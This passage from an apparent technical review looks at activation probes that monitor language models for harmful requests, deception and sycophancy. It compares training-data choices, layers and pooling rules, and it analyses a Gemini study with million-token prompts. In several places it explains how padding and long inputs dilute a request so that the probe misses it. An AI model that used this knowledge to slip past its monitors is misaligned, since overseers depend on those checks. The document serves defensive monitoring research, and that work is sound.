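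For the small numbers in the table, Checkervarty also relied on a labelled development set from the same sources as the test, and stopped training each probe when it performed best on that set. The set contained between 290 and 1,908 conversations, depending on the property. A developer with 80 synthetic examples and no real ones could not do this, and the difficulty Kramár and colleagues had in selecting good probes with narrow validation data suggests that it matters. Checkervarty also measured only AUROC, so the study does not show whether more examples would still help at a low FPR.

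### Hard negatives and variety among harmful texts

Hard negatives break the link between a cue and the label. In the urgency example, training on harmless urgent texts penalises a probe that responds to urgency alone. Bajwa and Poesio used such training data for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. In 29% of their non-sycophantic examples, the assistant agrees with a user who is right. These replies read just like sycophantic ones, so a probe that had learned to detect only agreement would misclassify them.

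But hard negatives alone leave a gap. Take a probe with α = 1, β = 1 and b = −1:

| Text | In the training data | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful and urgent | Yes | 1 |
| Harmless and calm | Yes | −3 |
| Harmless and urgent (hard negative) | Yes | −1 |
| Harmful and calm | No | −1 |

This probe classifies all three kinds of training text correctly but misses every calm harmful request. The hard negatives show that urgent texts can be harmless, but no training example shows that a harmful text can lack urgency. To rule this probe out, the training set needs harmful texts that lack the usual signs. The harmful examples also need to vary in spelling and length, because almost all curated prompts are correctly spelled and short.

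Pairing examples can remove many cues at once. In three of Checkervarty's four test datasets for harmful replies, each prompt appears twice, once with a harmful reply and once with a harmless one. A probe that only detects dangerous topics gives both copies similar scores and does no better than chance. Developers can build training data the same way. This works less well for detecting harmful requests, where the prompt itself determines the label, but they can still match a harmful request with a harmless one on the same subject.

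The remaining weakness of Anthropic's probe is consistent with this. When Cunningham, Wei and colleagues set the thresholds of the probe and two separate classifiers so that each refused 0.1% of ordinary conversations, the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions than the classifiers did. They do not identify the cause, but scientific vocabulary is a plausible one, because the probe was trained to find requests about chemical and biological weapons.

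Filtering the data for giveaway words does not reliably stop a probe from relying on them. McKenzie and colleagues used such a filter, but their probe still made errors because of the word "emergency". Checkervarty's filters for vocabulary and for the shape of conversations had no effect when he applied them to his generated data. A filter removes only examples in which the cue is obvious, whereas hard negatives penalize the probe during training for relying on the cue.

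### Who wrote the text

Synthetic training data usually comes from a different model than the one the developer wants to monitor. This could matter for a probe applied to the model's replies, because the model may process its own replies differently from ones it would never have written. It matters less for a probe applied to requests, since those come from users. For that probe, the relevant difference is between requests invented by a language model and requests written by people.

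Checkervarty's experiments address only part of this question. None of his four writing models was among the four models he probed, so he did not compare a model's own text with text from others. He found that the choice of writing model had little influence on how many examples a probe needs. The writing model, the probed model and the level of detail in the prompt together explained less than 10% of the variance in half-gain size.

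The model that writes the training examples can still affect how good the probe is. Instruction probes trained on 590 detailed examples reached an AUROC of 0.93 when DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the examples and 0.71 when Nemotron-3-Ultra did. Llama-3.3-70B produced the best data for high-stakes situations but the worst for harmful replies, so a developer needs to compare several models on the property the probe will detect.

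Real conversations had a clearer advantage over generated ones. When Checkervarty trained probes on real examples of the same kind as the test data, the fitted level was 0.99 or higher for every dataset. With generated examples of the same kind, the median levels for the three properties were between 0.84 and 0.96. Generating more examples did not close this gap, but having a language model write a better prompt from samples of the real data raised the level by up to 0.23.

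### Restricting what the probe can read

Another approach is to keep cues away from the probe, most simply by excluding the tokens that contain them. In Bajwa and Poesio's deception data, a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) tells the assistant to be honest or deceptive. A probe trained on the prompt's tokens could get every label right from a single word, so Bajwa and Poesio train theirs only on tokens from the assistant's reply.

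Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, limit which directions in an activation a probe can use. For deception, they had the model answer ten questions as eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, seven honest ones, such as a fact checker, and a default assistant. For each character, they averaged the layer 14 activations across its answers and subtracted the mean over all characters. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which these vectors vary most. The first direction, u₁, clearly separated honest characters from deceptive ones, although the analysis did not use those labels.

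They then described each new text by its position along the first three directions and trained a probe on these three numbers. The probe's score is

z = v₁(u₁·x) + v₂(u₂·x) + v₃(u₃·x) + b = (v₁u₁ + v₂u₂ + v₃u₃)·x + b

This is still a linear probe on the activation x, but its weight vector has to be a combination of u₁, u₂ and u₃. The probe therefore cannot use any cue in the training data that is orthogonal to all three directions. It also loses any useful information outside these directions.

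The results on ten datasets about deception and sycophancy match this reasoning. For most pairs of datasets, probes on the three numbers did better than ordinary probes when trained on one dataset and tested on the other. The largest gains came where ordinary probes transferred badly. When training and test data came from the same dataset, some probes got worse.

The evidence is still limited. Mahadik and Skapars used only two models, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3 8B, and their test sets contain between 22 and 201 examples, which is too few to measure low FPRs. The method also relies on characters who display the behaviour. This suits deception by the model, but it is less clear which characters would help detect a user's request for malware, and Mahadik and Skapars do not know how to construct directions for arbitrary properties.

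Sparse autoencoders offer a more general set of directions, but the results have been disappointing in practice. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few directions, which it selects from a large dictionary. Many of these directions correspond to recognisable concepts, so a probe restricted to a few relevant ones might ignore accidental cues. McKenzie and colleagues nevertheless decided against sparse autoencoders because earlier work, including *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), suggested they were unreliable for monitoring.

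According to Bajwa and Poesio's summary, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research tested the idea by training several deception probes on Llama-3.3-70B and applying them to new kinds of data, such as a model hiding insider trading. An ordinary linear probe distinguished deceptive replies from unrelated conversations better than a probe based on sparse autoencoder features did. The two were about equally good at distinguishing deceptive replies from honest ones. Sparse autoencoders thus gave no advantage under distribution shift in this case, even though they take more compute to train and run.

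### Which layers to read

Google DeepMind's probes use one middle layer and Anthropic's use all of them, but only Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested the effect of the number of layers. They trained probes on different numbers of layers of Claude Sonnet 4 and applied them to about 7,000 conversations in which people had tried to get information about weapons. They counted an attack as successful if the model gave a harmful answer and the probe flagged no part of the conversation. The probe on all layers had the lowest attack success rate, about 1.4%.

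This comparison is more demanding than a test on random held-out examples, because none of the people who wrote the test attacks had contributed to the training data. But the attacks all covered the same subject as the training data, and none was written in response to these probes. The result shows that extra layers help against new attackers on a familiar topic, but not that they help when the topic or format changes.

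Extra layers might even do harm when a developer has only a few hundred training examples. A probe on one layer of Gemma 3 27B has 5,376 weights, and a probe on all 62 layers has 333,312. With more weights, a probe can fit more patterns that occur in the training data by accident. Anthropic had a large training set to counteract this, and using more than a quarter of it brought no further improvement.

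McKenzie and colleagues used cross-validation on the synthetic training data to choose the single layer their probe reads. Accuracy rose up to layer 30 of 80 and then declined slowly, so the exact layer made little difference. Bajwa and Poesio compared three behaviours on Llama-3.1-8B and found that the best layer depends on the behaviour and the data, so a developer cannot simply copy the layer from another project.

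Choosing a layer by cross-validation has the weakness that Fomin's experiments exposed, since a layer can score well because it makes an accidental cue easy to read. Early layers are an obvious risk because their activations are still close to the individual words. This risk is plausible, but Mitra (2026) is not evidence for it. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* reported a probe that flagged every harmless prompt on new data, but Mitra has since found errors in the evaluation code and no longer considers the paper's experimental results supported. Even in the original version, that probe read layer 15 of Llama, while layer 1 had the best training score. Leaving out whole datasets when comparing layers is an easy precaution.

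### The order of the choices

These choices depend on each other, so a developer saves work by making them in a sensible order.

1. List the kinds of text the probe will meet, and collect real examples of as many as possible. Even a few dozen are worth the effort. McKenzie and colleagues saw an improvement from 32, and both they and Checkervarty found that real data raised performance beyond what synthetic data achieved. Keep some of them for the test.
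2. Generate synthetic examples for every kind on the list, using the real ones to write the prompts. Include harmless texts with the typical signs of harm and harmful texts without them. The support for this last step is mainly the logic of the four-row table above, since none of these studies measured how much each type of example contributes.
3. Train a probe on a middle layer and measure how well each kind prepares it for the others. If transfer is good, around a hundred examples may be enough, and if it is poor, each kind needs its own supply. This rests on one study of three properties, and its formula is only accurate to within a factor of two or three.
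4. Compare other layers, and all layers together if there is enough data, by leaving out one dataset at a time. Anthropic's result is a good reason to try all layers, but it comes from one company's models and one subject.
5. Consider persona directions only if the probe still fails on the datasets left out. They have the least evidence behind them, and they can make a probe worse on the data it already handles.

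## Combining token scores in inputs of any length

The pooling rule, which combines the token scores into one, determines how input length affects a probe's output. A poor rule can make a probe fail on long prompts even if the probe scores every token correctly.

An invented example shows how the common rules differ. In a prompt of n tokens, 50 consecutive tokens make up a request for malware. The probe gives each of these tokens a score of +8 and every other token a score of −2, and the system flags the prompt if the pooled score is above 0. In the formulas below, s_j is the score of token j.

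### The mean

The simplest rule averages all the scores:

z = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_n) / n

For the example, this gives

z = [50 × 8 + (n − 50) × (−2)] / n = −2 + 500/n

The pooled score is 3 for a prompt of 100 tokens, −1.5 for 1,000 tokens and −1.9995 for a million. It falls to the threshold of 0 at 250 tokens, and the probe misses the request in any longer prompt. The mean in effect measures the harmful share of the text, and with these scores that share has to exceed a fifth for the probe to detect the request.

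Lowering the threshold to just above −2 would not help, because the scores of harmless tokens vary in practice. If they are independent and have a standard deviation of 2, the mean of n scores has a standard deviation of 2/√n. For a million tokens this is 0.002, four times the 0.0005 that the request adds to the mean. The request's contribution shrinks in proportion to 1/n and the noise only in proportion to 1/√n, so in a long enough text the noise always exceeds the request's contribution.

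Cunningham, Peng and colleagues give this as the reason their mean probe detected requests about biological weapons less well than the smallest separate classifier they tested. That classifier is a language model that needs about 0.6% of the main model's computation.

The mean works better for properties that are spread across a whole text. McKenzie and colleagues compared six pooling rules for detecting high-stakes conversations, and the mean did nearly as well as the best. They suggest this is because the stakes of a conversation often depend on all its tokens.

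### The last token

Another rule uses only the final score:

z = s_n

This formula doesn't average token scores, so other tokens can't dilute a request's score, but it relies on the language model's attention to bring information about earlier text into the final activation. The model learns to do this only as far as it helps predict text, and a request at the start of a prompt may be of little use for predicting what follows 900,000 tokens of code. In the example, the score is +8 if the request ends the prompt, but probably close to −2 if a code repository follows it.

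Cunningham, Peng and colleagues therefore ended each prompt with a question asking whether the text contained harmful biological information. This makes the model more likely to gather the relevant information at the end, and the probe always reads the same kind of token. This "suffix probe" was about as accurate as their best rule without a suffix. However, they estimated that processing the extra tokens takes roughly 3% of the model's computation, compared with 0.1% for the other probes. In McKenzie and colleagues' comparison, probes that read only the last token, without such a question, consistently performed poorly.

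### Softmax attention

An attention probe learns which tokens should count. For each token it computes an attention score a_j, which determines the token's weight, and a value v_j, which takes the place of s_j. The pooled score is

z = [exp(a₁)v₁ + … + exp(a_n)v_n] / [exp(a₁) + … + exp(a_n)]

The division makes the weights add up to 1. This way of turning scores into weights is called softmax. In McKenzie and colleagues' probe, a_j and v_j are two different weighted sums of the activation's entries. Kramár and colleagues first pass each activation through a neural network with two layers of width 100. They also use several heads, each with its own attention scores and values, and add up the results.

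If all attention scores are equal, the formula reduces to the mean. If one token's attention score is far above the others, the result is close to that token's value. The probe can thus learn to ignore filler, but how well this works depends on the amount of filler. A token whose attention score is 8 above all the others has the weight

exp(8) / [exp(8) + n − 1]

Since exp(8) is about 2,981, the weight is 0.75 among 1,000 tokens and 0.003 among a million.

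Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that this loss is unavoidable. If the highest and lowest attention scores among n tokens differ by δ, no token can have a weight above exp(δ)/n. To keep a token's weight constant as the input gets longer, the gap has to grow with the logarithm of the length. If the input grows from 1,000 tokens to a million, the gap has to increase by ln(1,000), or about 6.9, so a gap of 8 would have to become 14.9.

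Veličković and colleagues also measured the gap in the attention heads of two Gemma models as the models processed a code file of about 4,000 tokens. The gap averaged 5.7 in the smaller model and 5.8 in the larger one, with maximums of 14.8 and 32.7. These heads belong to language models, and a probe could learn a larger gap. But training on short prompts does little to widen the gap, because a gap of 8 already puts most of the weight on the important token. They saw the effect of this in a small network trained to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. Its attention was sharply focused within sets of that size but spread more evenly as the sets grew.

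In the malware example, suppose each of the 50 tokens has an attention score 8 higher than the rest. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, their combined weight is 0.99 and the pooled score is 7.9. In a million-token prompt, their weight is 0.13 and the pooled score is −0.7, so the probe misses the request. The probe can detect the request in prompts of up to about 596,000 tokens, compared with 250 when averaging the token scores.

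Even this limit assumes that no other tokens in the prompt have high attention scores. If one in 1,000 of the harmless tokens had the same high score, as might happen in a repository of security tools, the request's weight in the million-token prompt would fall below 4% and the probe's score would fall to −1.6.

### The maximum of each head

Kramár and colleagues avoid dilution with a rule they call MultiMax. It drops the attention scores, takes the highest value that each head gives to any token, and adds these maxima:

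z = max(values of head 1) + max(values of head 2) + … + max(values of head H)

With a single head, the score in the example is 8 at any length. Dilution leads to missed attacks, as shown by the error rates Kramár and colleagues report for softmax attention on long prompts. They nevertheless describe the rule as a cure for false alarms that softmax attention causes on such prompts.

Tests on shorter texts also favour the maximum token score when the evidence may be in one place. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) used probes to detect false statements in long answers by language models. The maximum had the highest average score of all methods in each of six conditions. With the model Mistral-Nemo, its lead over the mean grew from 8.1 to 12.1 AUROC points as the average answer length grew from 237 to 922 tokens.

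The drawback is that the maximum depends entirely on the most extreme token. Suppose that a harmless token has a probability p of scoring above the threshold by chance. If tokens are independent, the probability that at least one of n tokens does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ 1 − exp(−np)

If p is one in a million, this gives a false alarm in 0.1% of prompts with 1,000 tokens, 9.5% of prompts with 100,000 tokens and 63% of prompts with a million tokens.

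Neighbouring tokens share most of their context, so their scores are not independent, and stray high scores probably come in groups. If the average group has 10 tokens and p stays the same, a million-token prompt contains 0.1 groups on average, and the chance of a false alarm falls to about 10%. The stray scores may also be concentrated in certain prompts. If they all occurred in the 1% of harmless prompts that discuss malware, the FPR could not exceed 1%. If every prompt contained exactly one, the system would flag every prompt. Measurements on short texts therefore give only an upper limit of np for the FPR on long ones, which is 100% at a million tokens.

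Using several heads makes the problem worse, because each head takes its maximum separately. One head may respond to a password in one file and another to a network scan in a different file. A million tokens of harmless code contain something that each head responds to, so the sum of their scores can be high even though no single passage looks harmful.

"Max pooling" can also mean taking the highest value of each activation entry across tokens and applying the probe to the resulting vector, as in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026). This combined vector can score higher than any actual token. For example, if a probe has two weights of 1, tokens with activations (5, −5) and (−5, 5) both score 0, but the combined vector (5, 5) scores 10. On single sentences, this version was the best of three rules for detecting social and governance topics, while using the last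 token was best for environmental ones. A developer who copies a max pooling rule from another project needs to check which version it uses.

### What padding does

Padding is harmless text around a harmful request. Programmers add it unintentionally when they paste in a repository, and attackers can add it on purpose. When a probe combines token scores with a mean or softmax attention, each padding token reduces the weight on the request, which makes the request harder to detect.

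Padding after the request cannot lower the maximum token score, because later tokens do not affect earlier activations. Padding before the request changes the request's activations and may raise or lower their scores.

The larger problem with using the maximum is that long harmless prompts cause false alarms, so the developer has to raise the threshold. Suppose harmless token scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 2, and the developer accepts false alarms on 0.1% of harmless prompts. For prompts of 1,000 tokens with independent scores, each token can have a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, which puts the threshold at about 7.5. For prompts of a million tokens, the chance has to be one in a billion, which raises the threshold to about 10. The probe then misses the request in the example, which only reaches 8.

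A real request's scores would vary too, and the highest might still exceed 10, but the developer can no longer rely on the margin that the maximum seemed to offer. Setting a separate threshold for each range of lengths would protect detection on short prompts, but it would not help the probe detect the request in the long one.

### Averaging over short stretches

A request usually raises the scores of many neighbouring tokens, whereas a stray high score may appear on only one. Two rules therefore average the scores over short stretches of text and take the highest average.

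The first, which Cunningham, Peng and colleagues introduced, is an exponential moving average (EMA) combined with a maximum:

E_j = αs_j + (1 − α)E_(j−1), with E₀ = 0

z = max(E₁, E₂, …, E_n)

They chose α = 0.5 because it did best in preliminary experiments. The current token then has a weight of 1/2, the one before it 1/4, and so on, which gives the last five tokens 97% of the total weight. In the example, the average is about −2 before the request and 8 − 10 × 0.5^m after the request's first m tokens. It reaches 3 after one token, 5.5 after two and almost 8 after ten, whatever the length of the prompt.

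A single stray token with a score of 8 also raises this average to 3, so an α of 0.5 gives little protection. With α = 0.1, the stray token raises the average only to −1, and the request still raises it to 7.9. But a very short request may end before the average has risen far enough.

The two studies that use this rule average different quantities. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues convert each token's score to a probability with the sigmoid function before averaging, while Kramár and colleagues average the raw scores. A probability cannot exceed 1, so if the average is 0.12 (the probability for a score of −2), one extreme token can raise it to at most 0.56. With raw scores, a token scoring 20 would raise the average from −2 to 9.

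Starting the average at 0 also affects raw scores differently from probabilities. A probability can't be lower than 0, but a typical harmless token has a raw score below 0. In the example, the highest raw average for an entirely harmless prompt is therefore −1, at the first token, instead of −2.

The second rule uses windows of fixed length. McKenzie and colleagues took the plain mean of every 40 consecutive token scores and kept the highest. Kramár and colleagues use windows of 10 tokens and weight the tokens by attention. For a window that ends at token t, the average is

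W_t = [exp(a_(t−9))v_(t−9) + … + exp(a_t)v_t] / [exp(a_(t−9)) + … + exp(a_t)]

and the pooled score is the highest W_t. Both sums cover only ten tokens, so the length of the prompt does not affect a token's weight within its window. Any window inside the request has an average of 8.

The table compares the rules on the request and on a harmless prompt containing one stray token, which has a score of 8 and an ordinary attention score. The request and the stray token are each in the middle of their prompts, and the last token of each prompt scores −2.

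| Rule | Request among 1,000 tokens | Request among 1,000,000 tokens | Stray token among 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −1.5 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Last token | −2.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Softmax attention | 7.9 | −0.7 | −2.0 |
| MultiMax with one head | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| EMA (α = 0.5) with maximum | 8.0 | 8.0 | 3.0 |
| Attention windows of 10 tokens | 8.0 | 8.0 | −1.0 |

Averaging also allows a lower threshold. If the ten scores in a window are independent and have equal weights, the standard deviation of their average is 2/√10, or 0.63, instead of 2. The threshold that gives a false alarm in 0.1% of million-token prompts is then about 1.8 instead of 10, far below the request's score of 8.

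This gain shrinks when stray high scores come in groups, because a group that fills a whole window raises its average as much as a real request does. Dependence between tokens therefore reduces the advantage of windows over the maximum, and it also makes false alarms rarer for the maximum.

Attention weights can also weaken the protection. If the stray token's attention score is 8 higher than its neighbours' scores, it gets 99.7% of the weight in its window, and the window's average is 7.97. This could easily happen, because the probe computes the attention score and the value from the same activation, and an unusual activation may raise both.

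Averaging over windows also relies on harmful tokens being close together. If the 50 harmful tokens were scattered across the prompt, one to a window, and had ordinary attention scores, every window would average −1 or less and the probe would miss them all, whereas taking the maximum token score would still detect them. A longer window averages out more noise but dilutes short requests more, so the best length depends on how much text a harmful request usually takes up.

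The attention-window probe has ten heads by default, but the published formula covers only one and doesn't specify whether all heads share a window or one is selected separately for each head. With a shared window, all ten heads have to respond to the same passage, while with separate windows their scores can come from unrelated passages, as with MultiMax.

### Using one rule in training and another in deployment

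A developer can train a probe with one pooling rule and deploy it with another. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues train their EMA probe as an ordinary mean probe and apply the moving average only in use. This makes training cheap, because the mean of the token scores equals the score of the mean activation:

(1/n) Σ (w·x_j + b) = w·[(1/n) Σ x_j] + b

Training a probe on the mean token score requires only one averaged vector for each text, whatever its length. This shortcut doesn't work for the maximum, because the highest-scoring token can change as the weights change.

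Training is also less stable with a maximum, because only one token per head contributes to the gradient, and at the start the random initial weights determine which one. With the mean, every token contributes equally. Softmax attention lies between these extremes because it gives many tokens some influence and gradually concentrates on the useful ones. Kramár and colleagues trained some MultiMax probes with the maximum and others with softmax attention.

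Switching rules after training is dangerous because training does not penalise errors that appear only under the second rule. Suppose that a harmless training text has ten tokens, one scoring 8 and nine scoring −4. Their mean is −2.8, so a mean probe classifies the text correctly with a loss of only 0.06. If the developer then deploys the probe using the maximum token score instead, the same text scores 8 and causes a false alarm.

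Switching from softmax attention to MultiMax after training creates a similar problem. A token's value affects the pooled score in proportion to the token's weight, so training hardly affects the value if the weight is close to 0, and the value may be high for no good reason. MultiMax ignores the weights and considers every value. Attention windows depart less from the training rule because they keep the attention scores, but a window made up entirely of tokens with weights close to 0 still averages their values, and that average may be high.

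A developer could instead keep the attention scores and select the value of the token with the highest one. Veličković and colleagues argue that this can also reduce accuracy in a trained network. Softmax attention needs large weights to become sharp, and large weights encourage overfitting, so the highest attention score may belong to the wrong token. Selecting only that token removes the influence the right token would still have under softmax.

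*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) tested one such mismatch by fitting probes to the last token and then applying them to every token. Taking the maximum score lowered the AUROC in all six comparisons, by up to 0.10 for truthfulness. Averaging over tokens also lowered the AUROC for truthfulness, but made no significant difference for the sentiment of reviews, which runs through the whole text. The study did not include probes trained on all tokens, so it does not show that the maximum is a poor rule in itself.

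Another option is to match the training loss to how the probe will be used. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues use a loss that concentrates the gradient on the tokens most relevant to the classification. Their probe can then confidently rate the beginning of a text as harmless even if the text becomes harmful later.

### Updating an attention probe token by token

Softmax attention seems to require a lot of memory and computation on long texts because every weight depends on a sum over all tokens. A monitor that updates its score after each token would have to keep all earlier activations and repeat the sum each time. For a million tokens, the activations of one layer of Gemma 3 27B take about 11 GB at two bytes per entry, and repeating the sum for every token would take about 500 billion steps.

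Kramár and colleagues show that two stored numbers per head are enough. Let Z_n be the denominator of the attention formula after n tokens, and A_n the pooled score:

Z_n = exp(a₁) + … + exp(a_n)

A_n = [exp(a₁)v₁ + … + exp(a_n)v_n] / Z_n

The numerator is then Z_n A_n. When the next token arrives with attention score a and value v, both sums gain one term:

Z_(n+1) = Z_n + exp(a)

A_(n+1) = [Z_n A_n + exp(a)v] / Z_(n+1)

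Let β = exp(a)/Z_(n+1) be the new token's weight. Then Z_n/Z_(n+1) = 1 − β, and the update becomes

A_(n+1) = (1 − β)A_n + βv = A_n + β(v − A_n)

The pooled score moves towards the new value by a fraction β of the distance between them. The monitor can then discard the token's activation, so memory use stays constant. Each token takes the same small amount of work, so total time grows in proportion to the number of tokens, n.

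For example, after 999 tokens with an attention score of 0 and a value of −2, the total weight Z is 999 and the pooled score A is −2. If the next token has an attention score of 8 and a value of 8, its share of the total weight, β, is 0.75 and A rises to 5.5. If 999,999 of the earlier tokens come before it instead of 999, β is 0.003 and A rises only to −1.97.

The same update describes two of the other rules. With equal attention scores, β is 1/(n + 1) and A is the running mean. With β fixed at α, A is the exponential moving average. The moving average avoids dilution because it discounts old tokens at a constant rate, but this also fades an early peak, so a maximum is needed to preserve it.

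In practice, Z can become too large for the computer to represent, since exp(89) already exceeds the largest ordinary 32-bit number. Kramár and colleagues therefore store its logarithm, ℓ = log Z, and update it as follows:

m = max(ℓ_n, a)

ℓ_(n+1) = m + log[exp(ℓ_n − m) + exp(a − m)]

β = exp(a − ℓ_(n+1))

None of the exponents here is ever above 0, so the exponentials cannot overflow.

The basic method, keeping a running numerator and denominator, is older than its use in probes. *Self-attention Does Not Need O(n^2) Memory* (2021) describes it for language models and credits an earlier version to Jang and colleagues (2019).

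A probe can use the simple two-number update because it computes every attention score with the same fixed weights. In a language model's own attention, each new token has its own set of weights, called a query, which the model has to compare with all earlier tokens. The update also does not extend to a probe with several layers of attention.

The remaining rules also need only constant memory. MultiMax stores the highest value so far for each head, and the moving average stores its current and highest values. An attention-window probe stores the last ten attention scores and values for each head, along with the highest result so far. Developers therefore do not have to choose a less accurate rule to save memory or computation on very long inputs.

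## The Gemini study: trained on short prompts, tested on very long ones

Mathematically, mean pooling and softmax attention should miss short requests in very long prompts, and max pooling should raise false alarms. Kramár and colleagues tested this on real activations from Gemini 2.5 Flash as it read prompts of up to a million tokens. They trained almost all their probes on short prompts only, so the experiment shows which pooling rules still work at lengths far beyond the training data.

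### The setup

Each probe reads the layer halfway through the model and trains on 3,175 prompts to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. Training takes 1,000 steps of gradient descent, each using all the prompts. Kramár and colleagues first saved the activations to disk, so Gemini processed each prompt only once and small machines could train the probes. They recommend this for probes on a single layer. For probes on many layers, the files become much larger, and Anthropic's researchers advise computing the activations during training instead.

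Training a probe takes little compute, so the researchers could try 100 random starting points, or seeds, for each design and keep the one with the lowest error on the short validation prompts. The table gives their results for the main designs and for two language models that read the text directly. The last column is the weighted test error, which counts false alarms on ordinary prompts most heavily.

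| Design | FPR, long | FNR, long | FPR, multi-turn | FNR, multi-turn | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7% | 6.1% | 19.7% | 13.5% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 13.4% | 13.1% | 20.9% | 2.21% |
| Softmax attention, trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 1.3% | 4.9% | 29.3% | 2.38% |
| Attention windows in training, maximum in use | 1.9% | 1.7% | 11.5% | 22.0% | 2.50% |
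| AlphaEvolve, final design | 1.7% | 4.8% | 6.6% | 32.1% | 2.53% |
| Attention windows (selected probe) | 1.2% | 3.0% | 11.5% | 26.3% | 2.64% |
| Softmax attention | 0.0% | 87.9% | 3.3% | 35.9% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax | 7.8% | 0.4% | 3.3% | 30.5% | 5.35% |
| Linear, mean | 0.5% | 99.1% | 8.2% | 63.3% | 6.18% |
| Linear, EMA with maximum | 13.6% | 1.7% | 75.4% | 5.4% | 8.63% |
| Softmax attention in training, maximum in use | 44.0% | 0.0% | 70.5% | 2.7% | 21.93% |
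| MultiMax with 20 heads | 82.1% | 0.0% | 9.8% | 20.9% | 38.14% |

### Long prompts

The mean-pooled linear probe missed 229 of the 231 long attacks but only 14% of the short ones. The softmax attention probe missed 203 of the long attacks. The surrounding code dilutes stray high scores as well as real attacks, so these probes also rarely raise false alarms on long prompts.

MultiMax with 20 heads caught every long attack but also flagged 667 of the 812 harmless long prompts. The code alone would have triggered it in most cases, so its perfect detection rate means little. The selected probe, which averages over windows of ten tokens, flagged 10 of the harmless prompts and missed 7 of the attacks. It missed 8.6% of short attacks but a smaller share of long ones. This difference probably isn't due to length, since the long attacks use a separate set of requests, which may be easier to recognise.

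These results do not fit the paper's description of MultiMax as a fix for softmax attention's false alarms. In a second table, which uses different error weights, softmax attention again raised no false alarms on long prompts and missed 92% of long attacks. The description would fit the probe that was trained with softmax attention but used with the maximum, since that probe flagged 44% of harmless long prompts, but the paper does not make that connection.

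That probe also shows the danger of changing the pooling rule after training. Three probes in the table use the maximum at test time with the default number of heads, but differ in the rule used during training. The FPR on long prompts was 44% after training with softmax attention, 7.8% with the maximum and 1.9% with attention windows. Training with windows penalises high values on small groups of tokens, which may be why few stray high values remain for the maximum to select.

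Adding heads raised the false positive rate (FPR) when the probe used the maximum. Going from 10 heads to 20 raised the long-prompt FPR from 7.8% to 82.1% for MultiMax, and from 1.9% to 6.5% for the probe trained with windows. When windows were also used at test time, the rate stayed about the same (1.2% and 1.0%). The increases are what one would expect if each head takes its own maximum over a million tokens and the probe adds them up. However, the exact figures depend on chance, because each comes from one chosen seed and results for designs that use the maximum vary widely between seeds.

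### What the overall error rewards

Softmax attention misses 88% of long attacks but still has a lower overall error than MultiMax, which misses 0.4%, because the overall error gives far more weight to false alarms on long prompts than to missed long attacks. In the published figures, each percentage point of false alarms on long prompts adds 0.44 points to the overall error, while each percentage point of missed long attacks adds only 0.018. Softmax attention's missed long attacks therefore add 1.5 points to its overall error, and the false alarms of MultiMax with 20 heads add 36 points to its own.

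The weakness of softmax attention is specific to long attacks. By the same calculation, if it had missed 3% of them, as the selected probe did, and its other rates had stayed the same, its overall error would have been about 2.0%. That is lower than the error of any probe in the table and about the same as that of Gemini 2.5 Flash. A service that accepts only short prompts would therefore have little reason to prefer a probe that uses windows.

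With the study's earlier weight of 1 for missed attacks, the thresholds are stricter and the chosen seed sometimes differs. The selected design then flags 0.4% of harmless long prompts and misses 10% of long attacks, while the final AlphaEvolve design flags 0.2% and misses 30%. The two designs have similar results at the main setting, but the windowed design performs better when the developer wants fewer false alarms.

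The comparison with language models also depends on the weights. According to the text, the probe trained with windows and used with the maximum outperforms all the language models, but in the table it beats only Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which has an error of 3.71%. Under the earlier weights, two windowed probes narrowly beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, with errors of 0.87% and 0.88% against 0.94%, so the claim in the text may be left over from that version. The language models were at a disadvantage in that comparison because they output only yes or no, and nobody could adjust their thresholds to the weights. The results better support the paper's more cautious claim that the best probes come close to Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

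### Conversations that turn malicious

No probe in the study handles attacks that develop over several turns well. The selected probe missed 68 of 259 such attacks and flagged 7 of the 61 harmless conversations about security. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed half as many attacks but flagged 12 harmless conversations. The linear EMA probe missed only 5% of the attacks but flagged 46 of the 61 harmless conversations.

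Probes that miss fewer attacks tend to flag more harmless conversations, and most of the differences between designs seem to reflect this trade-off. The multi-turn ranking also bears little relation to the ranking on long prompts. MultiMax with 20 heads, the worst design overall, did slightly better than the selected probe on both multi-turn error rates. Training softmax attention on long prompts almost eliminated its misses on long attacks but lowered its multi-turn FNR only from 36% to 29%.

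One likely reason is that multi-turn attacks make up only 1.3% of the training prompts. The pooling rule may also matter, because a request spread over several innocent-looking messages might not produce a single passage with high scores. The study does not separate these explanations, because it never varies the number of conversations in the training set. Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalisation requires varied training data as well as a better design.

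### Training on long prompts instead

An alternative to a new pooling rule is to add long prompts to the training set. With this change, the share of long attacks that softmax attention missed fell from 88% to 1.3%, and its overall error fell from 3.53% to 2.38%. The softmax attention formula can therefore work on a million tokens if the probe is trained to separate important tokens from filler sharply enough.

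Training on long prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, mostly because of the data that had to be moved. Google has not published Gemini's width, but at the width of Gemma 3 27B, one layer's activations for a hundred long prompts would fill more than a terabyte. The activations do not fit in the memory of the processors that train the probe, so the training program has to keep swapping them in and out. The researchers had to use smaller batches, rotate between datasets to keep the mix even, and write their own loading software, which made the processors about five times as productive.

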